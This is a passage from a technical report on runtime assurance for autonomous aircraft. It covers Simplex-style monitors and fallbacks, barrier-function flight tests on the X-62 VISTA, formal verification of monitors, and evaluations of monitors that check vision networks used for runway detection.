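where v is the speed, a the braking deceleration, θ the heading error, t the delay before the brakes act and e the allowance for error in the measured position.

The aircraft needs v²/2a, or 8.3 metres, to stop. Because it is moving at an angle, only 2.85 metres of that is sideways, so at this speed and heading R extends to about 7.15 metres from the centreline. If it takes half a second for the monitor to detect the problem and the brakes to respond, the aircraft rolls another 2.5 metres, of which 0.86 metres is sideways. The designer also keeps 1 metre in reserve in case the aircraft is further out than the monitor's estimate. The threshold is therefore 10 − 2.85 − 0.86 − 1 = 5.29, or about 5.3 metres.

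In the worst case, the monitor measures 5.3 metres when the aircraft is at 6.3 metres. The aircraft drifts to about 7.1 metres before the brakes act, then stops just as it reaches the 10-metre bound.

The table shows how the threshold moves when one figure changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the example | Trigger threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 m |
| Speed of 7 m/s instead of 5 m/s | 2.2 m |
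| Heading error of 10° instead of 20° | 7.1 m |
| Braking at 0.75 m/s², as on a slippery surface | 2.4 m |
| Delay of 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 4.4 m |
| 2 m for estimation error instead of 1 m | 4.3 m |

Speed has a large effect because braking distance grows with its square. At 10 m/s, the aircraft would move 11.4 metres sideways during braking alone, so no threshold would work at this heading, even if the aircraft started exactly on the centreline. The only solution is to prevent the aircraft from going that fast at that heading.

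A good monitor recalculates the threshold as speed and heading change. An aircraft rolling parallel to the centreline needs no sideways room to stop, so its threshold could be 9 metres. A fixed threshold of 5.3 metres would stop that aircraft unnecessarily at 6 metres, and would be far too late for one moving at 7 m/s and at 20 degrees to the centreline.

The example also assumes that speed and heading stay constant during the half-second delay, when the network is still steering. If the network turns the aircraft away from the centreline at 10 degrees per second, the heading error will be 25 degrees by the time the brakes act, and the threshold has to be about 4.5 metres. Ordinary faults may seldom produce such a turn during the delay, but an attacker might try to. The designer should therefore assume the worst command the aircraft could physically carry out in that time.

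### Deciding when to switch

The taxi formula is a precomputed boundary. The designer works out the boundary of R before the aircraft moves and writes it as a function h(x) that is positive inside R and negative outside. During operation, the monitor predicts the state that the network's next command would lead to and calculates h there. If the result is positive, the command goes through. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. This needs very little computing power, and engineers have time to examine the boundary beforehand.

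For an aircraft in flight, the boundary is much harder to find, because the state includes roll, pitch, altitude, speed and several other variables that affect one another. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the methods for computing safe sets generally don't scale to complex systems, and that the computed sets may be much smaller than the largest possible one. A boundary that is too tight is still safe, but the monitor will reject many situations from which the aircraft could have recovered.

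Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback during operation. At every step, it calculates the path the aircraft would take if it followed the network's command for one more step and the fallback then took over. The monitor allows the command if this path stays within the bounds and ends in a state the aircraft can safely maintain. This can be a holding circle for an aeroplane or a standstill for a ground vehicle. The designer then only has to prove that this small set of final states is safe, and the simulation extends it to a much larger set from which the fallback can safely reach them.

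Simulation also lets engineers update the braking figure without recomputing a whole boundary. But the prediction gets less accurate further into the future, and the computer has to finish it in time. The computer also checks the path only at separate points, so it could miss a brief violation between them unless the designer adds a margin.

Some designs mix the two methods. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes switching logic that predicts one step ahead, which takes little computation, and starts the more demanding analysis only if the predicted state is outside the known recoverable region. It presents the choice of method as a trade-off between computation during operation and unnecessary caution.

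### A fallback that nobody has verified

In the usual Simplex design, engineers have to prove in advance that the fallback works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machinery.) The fallback in this design can be another neural network, and it can sometimes be wrong.

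The design always keeps a checked plan in memory. At each step, the main controller proposes a command, and the fallback controller proposes a sequence of commands that starts with that one and is meant to lead to safety. A verified decision module then checks whether the sequence would keep the system within its bounds permanently if the last command kept repeating. If so, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command. If not, or if the check takes too long, it discards the new sequence and carries out the next command from the stored one.

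The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one. Mehmood and colleagues prove this by induction, and the proof holds whatever either controller proposes. They point out that a decision module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so they prove a second theorem, which gives conditions under which the main controller keeps control throughout. Each of the main controller's commands must leave a safe plan available, the fallback controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan. Few practical systems will meet all three conditions exactly.

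In a simulated test of Black-Box Simplex, 15 F-16s flew across a circle towards one another. When neural networks controlled the aircraft directly, two aircraft collided. With Black-Box Simplex, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern like traffic at a roundabout.

For a landing, a plan might be to follow the network for one more step, then go around and climb into a holding circle. The decision module would check that the climb clears the ground and any obstacles. A designer could then use a more capable fallback than anyone could certify, but would instead have to prove that the decision module and its model of the aircraft are sound. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the check needs an accurate model, but argue that conventional control theory needs one too.

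### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

Hobbs and colleagues mention that abrupt switching can wear the machinery and make passengers uncomfortable, for instance in a car that can only intervene by braking as hard as possible. Control may also switch rapidly back and forth near the threshold. A control barrier function avoids a sudden switch by changing the command only as much as safety requires.

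It starts from a function h(x) that is positive inside the set to be protected and zero at its edge. Among all possible commands u, the filter chooses the one closest to what the main controller wanted, subject to the condition

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here ḣ is the rate at which h would change under the command u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, α(h) is large, so h can fall quickly. Close to the edge, h can fall only slowly, and at the edge it cannot fall at all.

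In an invented example, h is an aircraft's height above a minimum altitude, the command sets its vertical speed, and α(h) is one tenth of h per second. The aircraft may descend at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the minimum, but at no more than 10 feet per second when it is 100 feet above. If the main controller commands a steady descent of 50 feet per second, the filter does nothing until the aircraft is 500 feet above the minimum, then gradually levels it off.

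A real aircraft cannot change its vertical speed instantly, so the designer must choose h so that a suitable command always exists within the limits of the controls. This again requires finding a recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend keeping an ordinary backup controller in case the filter finds no acceptable command.

Barrier functions suit a network that steers the aircraft better than one that estimates the aircraft's position. A false runway position has no "nearest safe" value that a filter could change it to. In a vision-based landing system, the filter would have to act later, on the autopilot's commands, and would need its own estimate of the aircraft's position.

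### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, uses simulation for run-time assurance. It continually predicts the path of one recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the terrain or the buffer, the system carries out the manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

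In May 2016, less than two years after it entered service, Auto GCAS saved a student pilot who had been turning at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its designers' first goal was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. They worried that pilots would turn off a system that intervened needlessly, and one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably be enough. A 1995 study therefore had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would just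 scrape the ground. An alert pilot would have pulled up by then. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or switch the system off.

Auto GCAS is the best evidence that an automatic recovery can save an aircraft in service, but that evidence doesn't apply directly to landing. Under its requirements, the system must not activate during landings, when the aircraft is supposed to approach the ground. It also must not start a recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a fault in the inertial navigation system could otherwise make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. The designers accepted sometimes losing this protection because acting on bad data could be worse than not acting.

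### The VISTA flights

Tests of barrier functions on a full-size aeroplane came much later. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report test flights on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that can fly under experimental software. As far as they know, these were the first flights of a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft with a control strategy based on barrier functions. They worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School and flew 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the complex function and deliberately tried to break the limits.

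Their system, Guardrails, combines online simulation with a gradual takeover. It continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and takes the smallest safety margin along the predicted path as h. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_backup, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

The constant β sets how close to the limit the system starts to take over. When the margin is large, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the recoverable set, h is zero and λ is one, so the aircraft follows only the backup command. This mixing is simpler to compute than the usual search for the closest safe command, which would have been difficult with an eight-variable model.

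In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed within both limits, and the pilot kept some control throughout. In another, he flew straight at a geofence, a virtual boundary around forbidden airspace. Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary and kept it on that course for about 25 seconds while he tried to roll towards the forbidden airspace. Later tests combined the geofence, an altitude floor and a limit on acceleration, and one lasted ten minutes.

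Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, though the aircraft slightly exceeded its acceleration limits of 0.2 and 4 g. Guardrails enforced these limits by capping the command, but the real controls overshot the command by fractions of a g because their response was more complicated than the one modeled. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and left out wind. A larger margin would have prevented the overshoots, but they show that a system can compute a safe command correctly and still break a limit.

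The gradual takeover had drawbacks too. When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between him and the backup. Guardrails also intervened further from the floor than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* gives three reasons for preferring a plain Simplex switch when computing power is limited: safety filters can chatter, systems that blend commands are hard to certify formally, and calculating all the states a system could reach takes a lot of computation.

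These flights are unusually relevant to deliberate attack because the main controller was hostile and the protection still worked. However, the pilot attacked only through the controls. The aircraft's sensors measured its altitude and position correctly throughout, so the tests provide no evidence about an attacker who can falsify those measurements.

### Proving the logic and the code

Flight tests cover only a few situations, but the safety argument is supposed to cover all of them, so NASA researchers have checked the Simplex argument by computer. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues describe the system as a hybrid program, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions such as switching. They built their proofs in PVS, a program that checks every logical step.

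Their central result reduces the safety of the whole system to three smaller proofs. Let M be the condition under which the monitor leaves the untrusted controller in charge, and let G be the condition that the fallback needs in order to succeed. M plays the role of T in the argument above, and G the role of R. The engineer has to prove that:

1. the system starts within its bounds, with M or G true;
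2. the untrusted controller cannot break the bounds between two checks by the monitor, and if M becomes false in that time, G is true;
3. whenever G is true, the fallback keeps the system within the bounds for as long as it runs.

The second proof includes the time between checks, τ, which simpler versions of the argument ignore. In one example, a drone flies towards another in a narrow space between buildings, and its fallback moves it sideways. To keep the distance D between them, the untrusted controller may stay in charge only while the gap is larger than

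D + 2V (τ + √(2D/A)),

where V is the top speed of each drone and A is the sideways acceleration. The square root is the time needed to move sideways by D, and the drones approach each other at up to 2V during that time. With invented values of 50 metres for D, 20 m/s for V, 4 m/s² for A and half a second for τ, the switch must happen at 270 metres. The time between checks accounts for 20 of those metres.

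In another example, in which one drone follows another, Slagel and colleagues discovered during verification that they had to limit τ to prove the system safe. Tests might easily have missed this requirement. The untrusted controller's inner workings can remain unknown in these examples, but its behavior is still restricted, because the proofs assume a maximum speed for the drone.

A proof about a mathematical model does not guarantee that the software on the aircraft matches the model. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for Copilot, a language NASA uses to write monitors for experimental vehicles. An engineer describes the monitor in a compact form, and Copilot translates the description into C code. The paper's tool, CopilotVerifier, tries to prove that the C code raises the same alarms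 as the description at every step and for every input. It also proves either that the code cannot crash or that it crashes only where the description would.

The tool found several errors in Copilot itself, including unsafe use of memory and incorrect C code. One was in the function that gives the sign of a number. For an input of zero, the description gave 0 but the C code gave 1. A fallback that relied on this function during taxiing could have steered the aircraft to one side when it was exactly on the centreline. Copilot's developers have corrected the errors.

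Scott and colleagues distinguish verifying a monitor (proving that the code matches its description) from validating it (showing that the description expresses the intended safety property). Suppose an engineer mistakenly enters a threshold of 7.3 metres instead of 5.3 for the taxiing aircraft. CopilotVerifier could prove that the code triggers at 7.3 metres, but the aircraft could still leave the pavement.

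### What the proof assumes

The safety argument is only valid if all of these conditions hold:

- **The aircraft starts in the trigger set.** If run-time assurance takes over supervision when the aircraft is already beyond recovery, no switch can help.
- **The model matches the aircraft.** If the brakes in the taxi example deliver only 0.75 m/s² while the threshold remains at 5.3 metres, the aircraft can end up nearly 13 metres from the centreline. Designers can allow for gusts and other disturbances, but only up to a limit that they choose in advance.
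- **The monitor and the fallback act in time.** With a delay of one second instead of half a second, the taxiing aircraft could overshoot its bound by almost a metre.
- **The fallback is available and works as assumed.** A go-around needs working engines and clear airspace, just as braking needs working brakes.
- **The bounds describe what is actually dangerous.** A limit on distance from the centreline does nothing to prevent a collision with a vehicle parked on it.
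- **The monitor knows the true state of the aircraft, to within a known error.** The proofs by Hobbs, Mehmood and Slagel and their colleagues all give the monitor x as an input. In practice, it has to estimate x from sensors that may be wrong, or that an attacker may have deceived.

The last condition is the most important for a vision-based landing system. If the position error in the taxi example is 3 metres instead of the 1 metre the designer allowed for, the aircraft can stop 12 metres from the centreline even if the switch, the brakes and the code all work exactly as the engineers proved they would. A monitor for a landing network therefore needs evidence about the aircraft's position that doesn't come from the network, and some way of knowing how wrong that evidence can be.

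## How can a verified monitor judge the output of a vision network?

A monitor can check a steering command by using physics to predict where it would take the aircraft. A vision network estimates where the runway is, and the laws of motion can't be used to tell whether that estimate is right. The monitor can check it only against other evidence of the runway's location. If a simple, verifiable program could get that evidence from the camera image, engineers would use that program instead of the network.

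In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) explain why the usual way of monitoring avionics fails for vision networks. A monitor for conventional avionics often works because engineers understand how the function turns inputs into outputs, so the monitor can check whether an output makes sense. Nobody can write this relationship down for a vision network. The monitor could check the output alone, but then someone has to define a safe output without reference to the image. Fenn and colleagues also criticise designs that adjust their safety margins to the situation, because such a design often has to perceive the situation first, which requires the kind of assured perception it was meant to provide.

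*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a landing system whose network marks possible runways in the image, each with a box, a confidence score and a set of keypoints such as the corners. The system keeps the candidate with the highest score and passes its keypoints to a solver that calculates the aircraft's position. A monitor for such a system can examine the image, the network's internal values, the keypoints, the computed position or the aircraft's later motion.

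### The aircraft's motion and a second position

Monitoring the aircraft's motion takes only conventional software, so the proofs in the previous section apply. During a landing, the monitor can check the speed, bank and rate of descent, and can reject a position that jumps between two images. But it will miss a smooth error. Suppose the network places the runway 300 metres too close. The aircraft flies a normal three-degree descent, at the correct speed and rate of descent, to a point 300 metres short of where it should touch down. It is about 16 metres too low the whole way, but the monitor can detect this only if another source supplies the distance to the runway.

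That source could be satellite navigation or an instrument landing system (ILS), which guides aircraft with radio beams from the ground. Engineers know how to certify both, and comparing two positions is simple. The comparison can't be more accurate than the sensor, though. Suppose the sensor can be off by up to 10 metres and a working network by up to 5. They can disagree by 15 metres when nothing has failed, so the monitor has to tolerate that much. It would then miss a network error of 25 metres if the sensor were 10 metres off in the same direction, because the two would differ by only 15. The designer has to show that the aircraft can survive a 25-metre error, or find a better sensor.

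The harder problem is that the monitor's sensor may be unavailable. *Robust Validation* presents vision-based landing as a backup for when GPS or ILS is degraded or unavailable, and a monitor that relies on them would fail in the same conditions. The designer could let the network operate only while GPS or ILS works, but the network would then lose much of its value as a backup.

### The runway's known shape

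A landing system also has the surveyed coordinates of the runway. Valentin and colleagues adapted their shape check from receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a method that satellite receivers use to find faulty signals. A receiver with more satellites than it needs can test whether their signals agree. A runway's four corners also provide more measurements than needed, with eight pixel coordinates for the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and orientation. The solver finds the position and orientation that fit best, then calculates where the corners should appear from there. If the gap (called the residual) between these points and the network's points is too large, the monitor rejects the network's set of points.

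A set of points can pass this test and still be wrong. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, therefore calculate how wrong the result could be. Their protection level is a bound on the error that holds with a specified probability, even if the test has missed a fault. For each direction, it is

PL = g λ + k σ.

Here g is the largest position error a fault can cause per unit of residual, and λ is the largest residual the fault could add and still have more than the permitted chance of escaping detection. The term k σ allows for ordinary noise. During operation, the system compares PL with an alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the manoeuvre. If PL is larger, the system declares itself unavailable and the aircraft must navigate by other means.

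Bruvik and colleagues state that the bound, called the protection level, is infinite unless the designer rules out faults that leave no residual. Such a fault occurs if all four corners move to where they would appear from another position, because they still fit the runway's shape perfectly. The method rules out these faults by assuming that most of the keypoints are sound. With four corners and six unknowns, it can handle only one faulty corner. It could handle two if other instruments supplied the orientation, and further keypoints, such as runway markings, would allow more.

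The method also assumes that corners fail independently, each with the same probability. If that probability were, for illustration, one in a thousand, two or more corners would fail together in about six images per million. That is far too often for a system that can't detect such faults and has to meet a target of one in a billion. Independence is also doubtful, because a misidentified runway edge, which Bruvik and colleagues list among the possible faults, could affect the corners at both ends. Satellite operators can estimate fault rates from years of records, but no equivalent exists for a network's keypoints, and the paper leaves that calibration to future work.

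Engineers could verify the code for all of this and check the runway's coordinates. The protection level would still depend on assumptions about the network's errors and on the uncertainty that the network itself reports for each corner.

### Conditions, images and internal values

Other monitors check for signs that the network is likely to be wrong, without estimating a position themselves. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts these monitors into three classes, which different research communities had developed separately.

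An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a system was designed for, and an ODD monitor checks that the aircraft is within those conditions. In one landing example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and banked by no more than 10 degrees. Because these are simple rules about measured quantities, engineers can verify and certify the monitor. However, it needs the aircraft's position from other sensors, and the network can still fail when every condition is met. Fenn and colleagues doubt that anyone can completely define the domain for a perception function. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), published work on vision-based landing rarely describes its domain in detail.

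An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor flags images unlike those in the training set. It may measure simple properties such as brightness, or use another neural network to analyze the content. It runs before the vision network and independently of it, so it will reject an unusual image even if the network would have handled it correctly.

An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks for signs that the network is failing on the current image. It may compare the network's internal values with those from earlier correct answers, or apply a threshold to the network's confidence score. It may also check the outputs for consistency, for example by flagging a runway that disappears for one frame. A network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so a high score alone is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

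### What "verified" means for a learned monitor

Engineers can write the rules for ODD monitors and some consistency checks by hand, but most OOD and OMS monitors get their limits from data. A tool like CopilotVerifier could prove that such a monitor's code correctly compares an image's brightness with the stored limits. It could not prove that an image within those limits is safe, because no requirement (φ in Goodloe's terms) defines which brightness values are safe.

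A learned monitor can be much easier to examine than a vision network. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, built one for TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing network. Their monitor was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. They trained it on 500 simulated runs to predict whether the aircraft would stray from the centreline. They gave it the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position, and deliberately left out the camera image.

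The first tree raised most of its alerts on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused errors in TaxiNet's output. But the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where long skid marks hid the centreline. The monitor could respond only to causes included in its data, and the tree had no data about skid marks. After the researchers added this data, the monitor handed control to a safe controller at those places and gave it back afterwards.

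Torfah and colleagues also trained their monitor to err toward false alarms rather than missed dangers. They didn't try to remove every miss, because people tend to ignore a monitor that raises too many alarms. At best, such a monitor has a statistical guarantee that, given enough simulated data, it will probably be right in most situations. This assumes that real situations occur about as often as they did in the simulations, and an attacker has no reason to keep to those frequencies.

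### A test on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested one simple monitor of each class. They trained a small object-detection network, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways from LARD, a collection of landing images made with Google Earth Studio. They had first discarded about 36% of LARD's training images because the aircraft was outside the ODD. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

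The network had to draw a box around the runway. Its answer counted as correct only if it marked nothing else and the overlap between its box and the true one was at least 70% of the area the two boxes covered together. It failed on about one image in five.

The ODD monitor checked only the aircraft's position and orientation, because the data set had no information on weather. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, edge content and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are), and rejected images with extreme values. To build the OMS monitor, the researchers recorded values from the network's last layer for correct detections in training and divided them into groups. Each group defined a box, which is an allowed range for each value, and the monitor rejected detections that fell outside all the boxes.

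They used three measures, adapted from earlier work on safety monitors by some of the same researchers:

- **Safety gain:** the number of images that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected, divided by the number of all images.
- **Residual hazard:** the number of images that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted, divided by the number of all images.
- **Availability cost:** the number of images that the network got right and the monitor rejected, divided by the number of all images.

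Suppose a network gets 80 images right and 20 wrong, and a monitor rejects 16 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. The safety gain is 0.12, the residual hazard is 0.08 and the availability cost is 0.16. These are fractions of all 100 images, so an availability cost of 0.16 means the monitor rejects a fifth of the 80 right answers. It accepts 72 answers, 8 of them wrong, so the error rate among accepted answers is 11%, compared with 20% without the monitor.

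The table gives the results on the ordinary test images. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the other three.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
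| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together caught about half of the errors (48%), and that their combined gain was nearly the sum of their individual gains, which they take as a sign that the classes complement one another. However, the monitors rejected 41% of all images to do this, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The network was still wrong on more than one in six of the images that passed all three monitors. Only the OMS monitor did clearly better than chance by itself, catching a fifth of the errors while rejecting about a tenth of the images.

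The test was partly an illustration. It used simple monitors, and an ODD monitor isn't really meant to find individual errors. The monitors also judged each image separately, whereas a landing system sees a stream of images and could wait for several rejections in a row, which would remove isolated false alarms. Even so, the paper concludes that such monitors reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

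A second experiment applied five kinds of corruption to the same images, each at three levels of severity, giving 15 corrupted versions of the test set. It left out the ODD monitor because that monitor checks the aircraft's position and can't detect a change in the image. Each cell in the table gives the results for low, medium and high severity.

| Corruption | Residual hazard, no monitor | Residual hazard, OOD | Availability cost, OOD | Residual hazard, OMS | Availability cost, OMS |
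|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.281 / 0.451 / 0.605 | 0.043 / 0.005 / 0 | 0.572 / 0.537 / 0.395 | 0.215 / 0.323 / 0.401 | 0.085 / 0.090 / 0.098 |
| Defocus blur | 0.246 / 0.421 / 0.616 | 0.173 / 0 / 0 | 0.267 / 0.579 / 0.384 | 0.192 / 0.327 / 0.486 | 0.082 / 0.116 / 0.154 |
| Fog | 0.242 / 0.261 / 0.293 | 0.153 / 0.062 / 0.012 | 0.311 / 0.587 / 0.666 | 0.192 / 0.204 / 0.213 | 0.076 / 0.086 / 0.090 |
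| Frosted blur | 0.272 / 0.386 / 0.407 | 0.220 / 0.327 / 0.124 | 0.144 / 0.134 / 0.433 | 0.223 / 0.326 / 0.324 | 0.092 / 0.108 / 0.104 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.319 / 0.600 / 0.816 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.679 / 0.400 / 0.184 | 0.280 / 0.563 / 0.769 | 0.114 / 0.146 / 0.085 |

The OOD monitor had a residual hazard of zero in six of the 15 cases, but in all six it rejected every image or nearly every one. In the heaviest fog, the network was right on 71% of the images, but the monitor rejected 95%. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare, and their ODD excludes fog anyway. An aircraft that met fog on approach would still have to go around or land by other means.

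The OOD monitor did worst on images with medium frosted-glass blur. The network's errors nearly doubled compared with ordinary images, but the monitor rejected about as many images. The blur presumably changed the four image properties too little for them to cross the monitor's limits.

The OMS monitor rejected fewer good images but missed most of the errors. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82% of the images, and the monitor caught about one in 17 of those failures. Adding it to the OOD monitor usually changed little. Its weakness under corruption is unsurprising because it relies on the network's internal values, which the corruption has disturbed.

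All of these corruptions imitate weather, lighting or camera faults. They affect the whole image, and nobody chose them to mislead this particular network. Dario and colleagues name adversarial attacks as a known cause of errors on images that otherwise resemble the training data, and they assign OMS monitors to detect them, but they didn't test any attacks. The experiment therefore can't show whether an attacker could evade these monitors, although the OMS monitors did worse than the other class on altered images.

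### Arranging the parts differently

A different architecture might reduce what the monitor has to do. Fenn and colleagues compared the patterns that aircraft designers already use with newer ones, many from research on cars.

In the simplest pattern, the network works alone, which they consider acceptable only where little depends on it. Adding a monitor that can switch the network off protects against wrong outputs but leaves the aircraft without the function. Adding a backup without a monitor requires the network to report its own failures, and they found little evidence that perception systems can. Run-time assurance has both a monitor and a backup. If these need level A, Fenn and colleagues say that current rules add three conditions:

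1. The network itself must meet at least level C.
2. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

Isolating the monitor from the network may be enough to meet the last condition. Fenn and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can meet the other two, and Dario's monitors, which missed about half of the errors, fall far short of the second. Separating the monitor from the network takes care, because a program that resizes and cleans up the image for both needs the monitor's assurance level too.

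The newer patterns change the output or the division of work. One replaces an uncertain value with a worst-case value that is safe to assume. This could work for the friction of a wet road, where a designer can assume the slipperiest surface, but no worst-case runway position is safe to fly towards. The pattern also relies on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty.

Another method enlarges the boxes that a detector draws around obstacles. A proof establishes how much larger a box must be to contain the whole object, given the lowest overlap seen in training. The proof assumes some overlap, so it doesn't cover an object that the detector missed entirely. Larger boxes are also of little use for landing, because the position calculation needs exact points.

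Another pattern divides the possible inputs between a network and a conventional program, as in the collision avoidance tables described earlier. Fenn and colleagues point out that if the conventional program has to be correct for every input, designers may ask why they need the network. In collision avoidance, the network saves memory and power, but nobody has a conventional program that is correct for every runway image.

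### Perception Simplex

Researchers working on cars made progress by giving the monitor an easier task than the network's. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked at four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In each, the software had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored it. They therefore designed a monitor that only checks whether something solid is in the way.

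To avoid a collision, a car needs the distance to the nearest part of the obstacle and a line on the road that it must not cross. It doesn't need to identify the obstacle or measure its full height. If the monitor underestimates the distance, the car brakes early, but if it overestimates the distance, the car may hit the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues therefore need a strict limit only on overestimates.

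Their monitor uses LiDAR, which measures distance with laser beams. On flat ground, the points where neighbouring beams land form a level line. At an obstacle, the line turns sharply upwards, and if its angle changes by more than 10 degrees, the program marks an obstacle. From the sensor's height and the angles of its beams, the researchers derived a condition under which the program always detects an obstacle:

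y ≥ m x + c,

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and m and c depend on the sensor and the program's settings. They call this a detectability model. It says how far away the monitor can reliably detect an obstacle of a given height, which in turn limits the car's speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where a is the braking deceleration, L the computing delay and D the distance available for stopping. In their simulation, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, the limit was 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. This corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres. Below that speed, the car will stop for any stationary obstacle at least that high, even if the network misses it.

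Bansal and colleagues also tested the detector on recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. In 16 clear-weather scenes, 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. The detector passed an automatic check on 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found them all. In 153 cases the label was misplaced or larger than the real object, and in the other 10 the detector had split one vehicle in two. The result is strong, but it rests partly on the researchers' own judgement of the difficult cases.

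The guarantee holds only if laser beams return from the obstacle, so it may fail for glass and highly reflective or absorbent surfaces. The researchers estimate that dense fog cuts the sensor's range to a hundredth of normal. They exclude deliberate interference with the LiDAR. The monitor can respond to a missed obstacle only by stopping the car. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tries to ease this limitation by letting the two layers exchange information.

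### What would the aircraft equivalent be?

The design might transfer to taxiing almost unchanged, since an aircraft on the ground can stop and a vehicle on the taxiway is a solid object. The monitor would need its own detectability model, because an aircraft's sensors sit at a different height and its wings can hit things beside its path.

Landing is much harder to monitor. The car's program discards flat ground, which would include the runway and its markings. The LiDARs in the study had ranges of 75 and 100 metres, which an aircraft approaching at 70 m/s would cover in less than a second and a half. Errors in either direction are also dangerous in a landing, whereas the car had a harmless direction of error. If the monitor accepts a runway position that is too close, the aircraft may hit the ground early, and if the position is too distant, it may run off the far end.

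A landing monitor could still have an easier task than the network, which has to find the runway in the image. The monitor only has to establish that the aircraft is inside a corridor from which it can land or go around safely. To do that, it needs a position with a known maximum error. Bruvik's protection level comes close, since it also turns a list of conditions into a limit on when the system may operate. But those conditions concern a neural network's mistakes, whereas the car's concern lasers and solid objects, which engineers can measure.

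Inertial sensors could supply a bound that doesn't depend on the network. The monitor would start from the last trusted satellite position and track the aircraft's movements from there, with the possible error growing over time. If the error grew by 0.2 metres per second and the corridor allowed for 10 metres (both invented figures), the monitor could work for 50 seconds after losing the satellite signal. An approach from three nautical miles at 70 m/s takes about 80 seconds, so an aircraft that lost the signal at the start would have to go around before it reached the runway.

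## What have demonstrations on aircraft shown?

The best-documented tests of monitored vision networks used flight simulators to simulate an aircraft taxiing. Several teams have flown learned functions on real aircraft, but most of those functions chose manoeuvres and did not interpret camera images. Landing monitors are at an earlier stage. Dario and colleagues judged individual runway images, and no aircraft acted on the network's output. Valentin and colleagues write that their methods address only a fraction of the overall requirements.

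### The taxiing network

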